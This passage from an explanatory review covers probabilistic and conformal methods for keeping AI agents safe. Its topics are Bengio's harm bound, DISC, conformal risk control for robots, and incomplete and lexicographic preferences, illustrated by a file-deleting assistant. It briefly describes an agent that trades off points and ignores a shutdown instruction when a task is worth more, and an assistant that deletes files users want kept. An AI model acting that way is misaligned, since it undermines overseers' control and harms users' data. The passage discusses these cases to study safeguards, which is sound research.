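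AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda, describes much of this as unsolved, including what language an AI system's prior over theories should use and how to tell whether an approximate posterior is close to the real one. GFlowNets are neural networks trained to sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability. There is no known efficient test of how closely they do this, because nobody can easily sample from the correct distribution for comparison.

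### A harm bound over all plausible theories

Averaging over theories can underestimate the chance of harm when the correct theory is in the minority. If ten theories are equally plausible, and nine give a 1% chance of harm while the tenth gives 60%, the average is 6.9%, even if the tenth is correct. Bengio and colleagues propose using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

Their main result starts from a fact about Bayesian updating. If the truth has prior probability $P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, however long the agent goes on learning. So the agent ranks its theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. That combined posterior is at most 1. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the truth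 therefore stays in the set $\mathcal{I}^\alpha$ of kept theories, and the highest risk in the set can't be lower than the true risk:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*, a) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{I}^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, a)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every action $a$ at every moment, even if the observations aren't independent. Because the guarantee covers all actions at once, no amount of search leads to the optimizer's curse, provided the planner computes the posterior exactly.

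In a simpler version for independent observations, the agent looks only at the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once there is enough data, the risk that theory predicts is at least the true risk, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is needed.

Both versions require the truth to be among the theories with a prior above zero. The main result also requires $\alpha$ to be small enough for the truth's prior, which nobody knows. If that prior were one in a million and $\delta$ were 0.05, $\alpha$ would have to be below one in 20 million. With $\alpha$ that small, a far-fetched theory can block an ordinary action. In the laptop example, which has only two theories, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 is enough to keep the theory that the model of the user is wrong. The bound is then 51% for the original plan and 30% for deleting the caches alone, so the assistant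 can't delete anything without asking.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine. The agent learns which arms pay well, and a payout above a certain level makes the machine explode, which ends the episode. In 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, a filter with a very small $\alpha$ prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting nearly every action. With a middling $\alpha$, it did about as well as a filter that used the plain average over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that were 50% likely to cause an explosion. The guarantee applies only when $\alpha$ is very small, because with 1,024 equally likely reward vectors, $\delta = 0.05$ requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005.

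The agent's list always contained the truth in this experiment, so it doesn't show how the filters compare when the list is incomplete.

The bound also depends on what counts as observed harm. A user may not notice for months that a folder has gone. While the records are accurate, two theories of harm, "the user lost something" and "the user reported a loss", predict the same data, and Bengio and colleagues point out that evidence can't favour the first. Once harm goes unrecorded, the evidence starts to favour the second. A small enough $\alpha$ very probably keeps both theories in the set until then, so the agent can at least avoid being the first to interfere with the records.

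### Calibrating on past cases

*Conformal prediction* doesn't need a correct model or prior. It checks a model's scores against past cases and sets a limit that would have worked for most of them. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, adapt it to planning. Their method, DISC, produces a whole set of permitted decisions, all of which are safe together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. (In conformal methods, $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate.)

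For example, suppose a clean-up assistant has estimated, for each file of 99 earlier users, the probability that the user wants it kept, and has since learned which files they wanted kept. For each user, it records the lowest estimate it gave to a file the user wanted kept. It uses the fifth-lowest of these 99 numbers as its limit and may delete any file whose estimate is below that. It can then delete a file that a new user wants kept only if that user's own number would be among the lowest five of all 100. If the new user is as likely as anyone else to hold any given rank, the probability of that is at most 5%.

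If the limit were 0.02, the assistant could delete the caches, with an estimate of 0.01, but not the old builds, with an estimate of 0.03. Bad estimates lower the limit until the assistant can delete little, but the guarantee still holds. With fewer than 19 earlier users, the method permits no deletions.

The guarantee covers the whole set, so the planner can choose any decision in it, which is another way to avoid the optimizer's curse. Older conformal planners first predict a range of possible truths and then look for decisions that are safe in all of them. Bao and colleagues show that this is stricter than necessary. An assistant can be wrong about backup-old without doing harm, as long as backup-old isn't in the permitted set. In their experiments, DISC met its target and left the planner more options.

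The 5% failure rate is an average over users and over possible samples of 99. The actual rate varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Because the rate is also averaged over users, if 4% of users treasure their old builds, the assistant could fail all of them and still meet its target.

The condition on ranks is *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. An assistant that acts repeatedly undermines this condition. After several clean-ups, the files left on a machine are disproportionately ones the user rescued, which was not true of the original sample.

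Robots that move among people have the same problem, because each state depends on the robot's earlier actions. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) use a version of the method that gives recent data more weight. Its guarantee includes an extra error term for how far the data departs from exchangeability. They say this term is difficult to compute, but they expect it to be small if conditions change gradually.

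They tested a robot in simulated crowds, with 100 runs in each of five layouts:

| Controller | Collisions | Safety condition broken | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty about people | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed safety margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin that adapts to the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin is clearly the most useful of the three, but a 53.2% violation rate is far higher than most people would expect from a high-probability guarantee. The theorem covers only a single time step, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. It also requires an additional margin that the controller's published steps omit. Gonzales and colleagues trained their model of pedestrians on recordings without robots, so the simulated people don't react to a robot as real ones might.

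### Disagreement that looks like noise

So far, we have assumed that there is one true preference, which the agent might get wrong. When many people supply the data, there may not be one. Suppose 1,000 users answer whether the assistant may delete old builds, and 600 say yes. Perhaps 600 users don't need their builds and 400 do, or perhaps nobody cares much and each user says yes with probability 0.6. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers scores deleting 0.41 points higher than not deleting. Yet deleting everyone's builds would break the safety limit for 400 users in the first case and possibly for none in the second.

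Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because all the users would repeat their answers in the first but only 52% would in the second. Another remedy, *distributional preference learning*, fits a spread of scores to each option instead of a single number, and a wide spread can be a sign that some people object. Neither remedy settles what to do about the 400. The question doesn't arise in Lin and Brown's crowd method, which assumes that all users share the same safety penalty.

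### Options a person can't rank

A single person can also lack a settled preference. Someone who has to give up either the only recording of a wedding or the only notes for a thesis may be unable to say which loss is worse. This differs from indifference, because an extra gigabyte of free space would settle the choice for an indifferent person but not for this one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the usual training data makes annotators pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them. They prove that a person forced to choose in this way will look irrational to the agent, since the person may pick at random and reverse the choice next time. In an assistance game, an agent has reason to defer less to someone who seems irrational, so forcing a choice can make it trust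 a sensible person too little.

They conclude that agents need *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. One way to represent these is to give the agent several utility functions and have it rank one plan above another only when every function scores it higher. The drawback is that many plans will then be unranked relative to each other, so the agent needs another rule for choosing, such as asking or leaving things alone.

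Their other proposal concerns values that don't trade off. Ordinary utilities are *Archimedean*, which means that however much one thing is worth, enough of something else outweighs it. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 justifies ignoring it. Benavoli and colleagues instead compare options on the shutdown instruction first and consider the task only to break ties, a *lexicographic* order like the one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. On the first comparison, shutting down is better if the person says to, and staying on is better if they don't. The paper shows that an agent with this ordering can be useful and still shut down on command, whereas one that adds up points for the task and for staying on can't do both.

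Strict priority works less well when the top value is a probability. Suppose one plan has a 1.000% chance of deleting something protected and frees 100 GB, while another has a 0.999% chance and frees nothing. An agent that puts safety strictly first takes the second plan. A chance constraint avoids this by treating all risks below $\varepsilon$ as equally acceptable. No gain can justify a risk above $\varepsilon$, but safety no longer has strict priority below it. The difficulty is smaller for a shutdown instruction, since the agent normally knows whether it has received one.

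### Preferences as the wrong target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who developed SIPS and CLIPS, has also questioned whether preferences are the right thing to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must do so, that a system serves one person by satisfying their preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

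Part of their case is that people construct preferences on the spot from reasons and values, so the result depends on context. Someone may be happy to lose old videos today and want them badly after a death in the family. An agent can assign a probability to that change of mind, but it can't learn from data whether today's wish or next year's should count, because that isn't a matter of prediction.

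The agent maximises an average that puts the values under every hypothesis on a single scale, and the choice of scale can change which plan it picks. Suppose "this user cares most about family" and "this user cares most about work" are equally likely. Plan A is worth 3 points under the first and −1 under the second, and plan B is worth −1 and 2. Plan A has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If the values under the second hypothesis are ten times as large, plan B has the higher average, 9.5 against −3.5. The agent can't tell from the user's behaviour which scale is right, because a person with values ten times as large and a $\beta$ a tenth as large would make all the same choices.

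Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the standards appropriate to their social role, and that the people those systems affect should negotiate the standards. A general assistant would aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such a standard might forbid permanently deleting the only copy of something without asking. It would apply on the laptop whether the estimated chance that the user minds is 30% or 3%, so an error in that estimate would do less damage. They present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument, and they don't test an assistant built this way.

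The best defence of the probabilistic approach is that it depends less on utilities than its usual examples suggest. The hypotheses in a posterior can be competing interpretations of a standard rather than only utilities. Shah, Li and Shah's robot already plans with a distribution over instructions about order and timing, and Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping a distribution over what a written safety rule means, so that the agent doesn't commit to a wrong interpretation. A role-based standard also leaves much uncertain. To obey the rule about only copies, for example, the assistant still has to judge whether backup-old is an only copy.

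This criticism weakens the cap less than it weakens the average. For each hypothesis, the cap requires knowing only whether the plan breaks the limit, and rescaling the values can't change that. An agent with incomplete preferences can also apply the cap. As for the average, Tan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Choosing between gigabytes and cached files is probably such a task, but choosing between a wedding video and thesis notes probably isn't.

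The defence doesn't determine what the limit should be. Before the agent can estimate whether a plan complies, someone has to decide whose objections count, at what time, and how small $\varepsilon$ should be.
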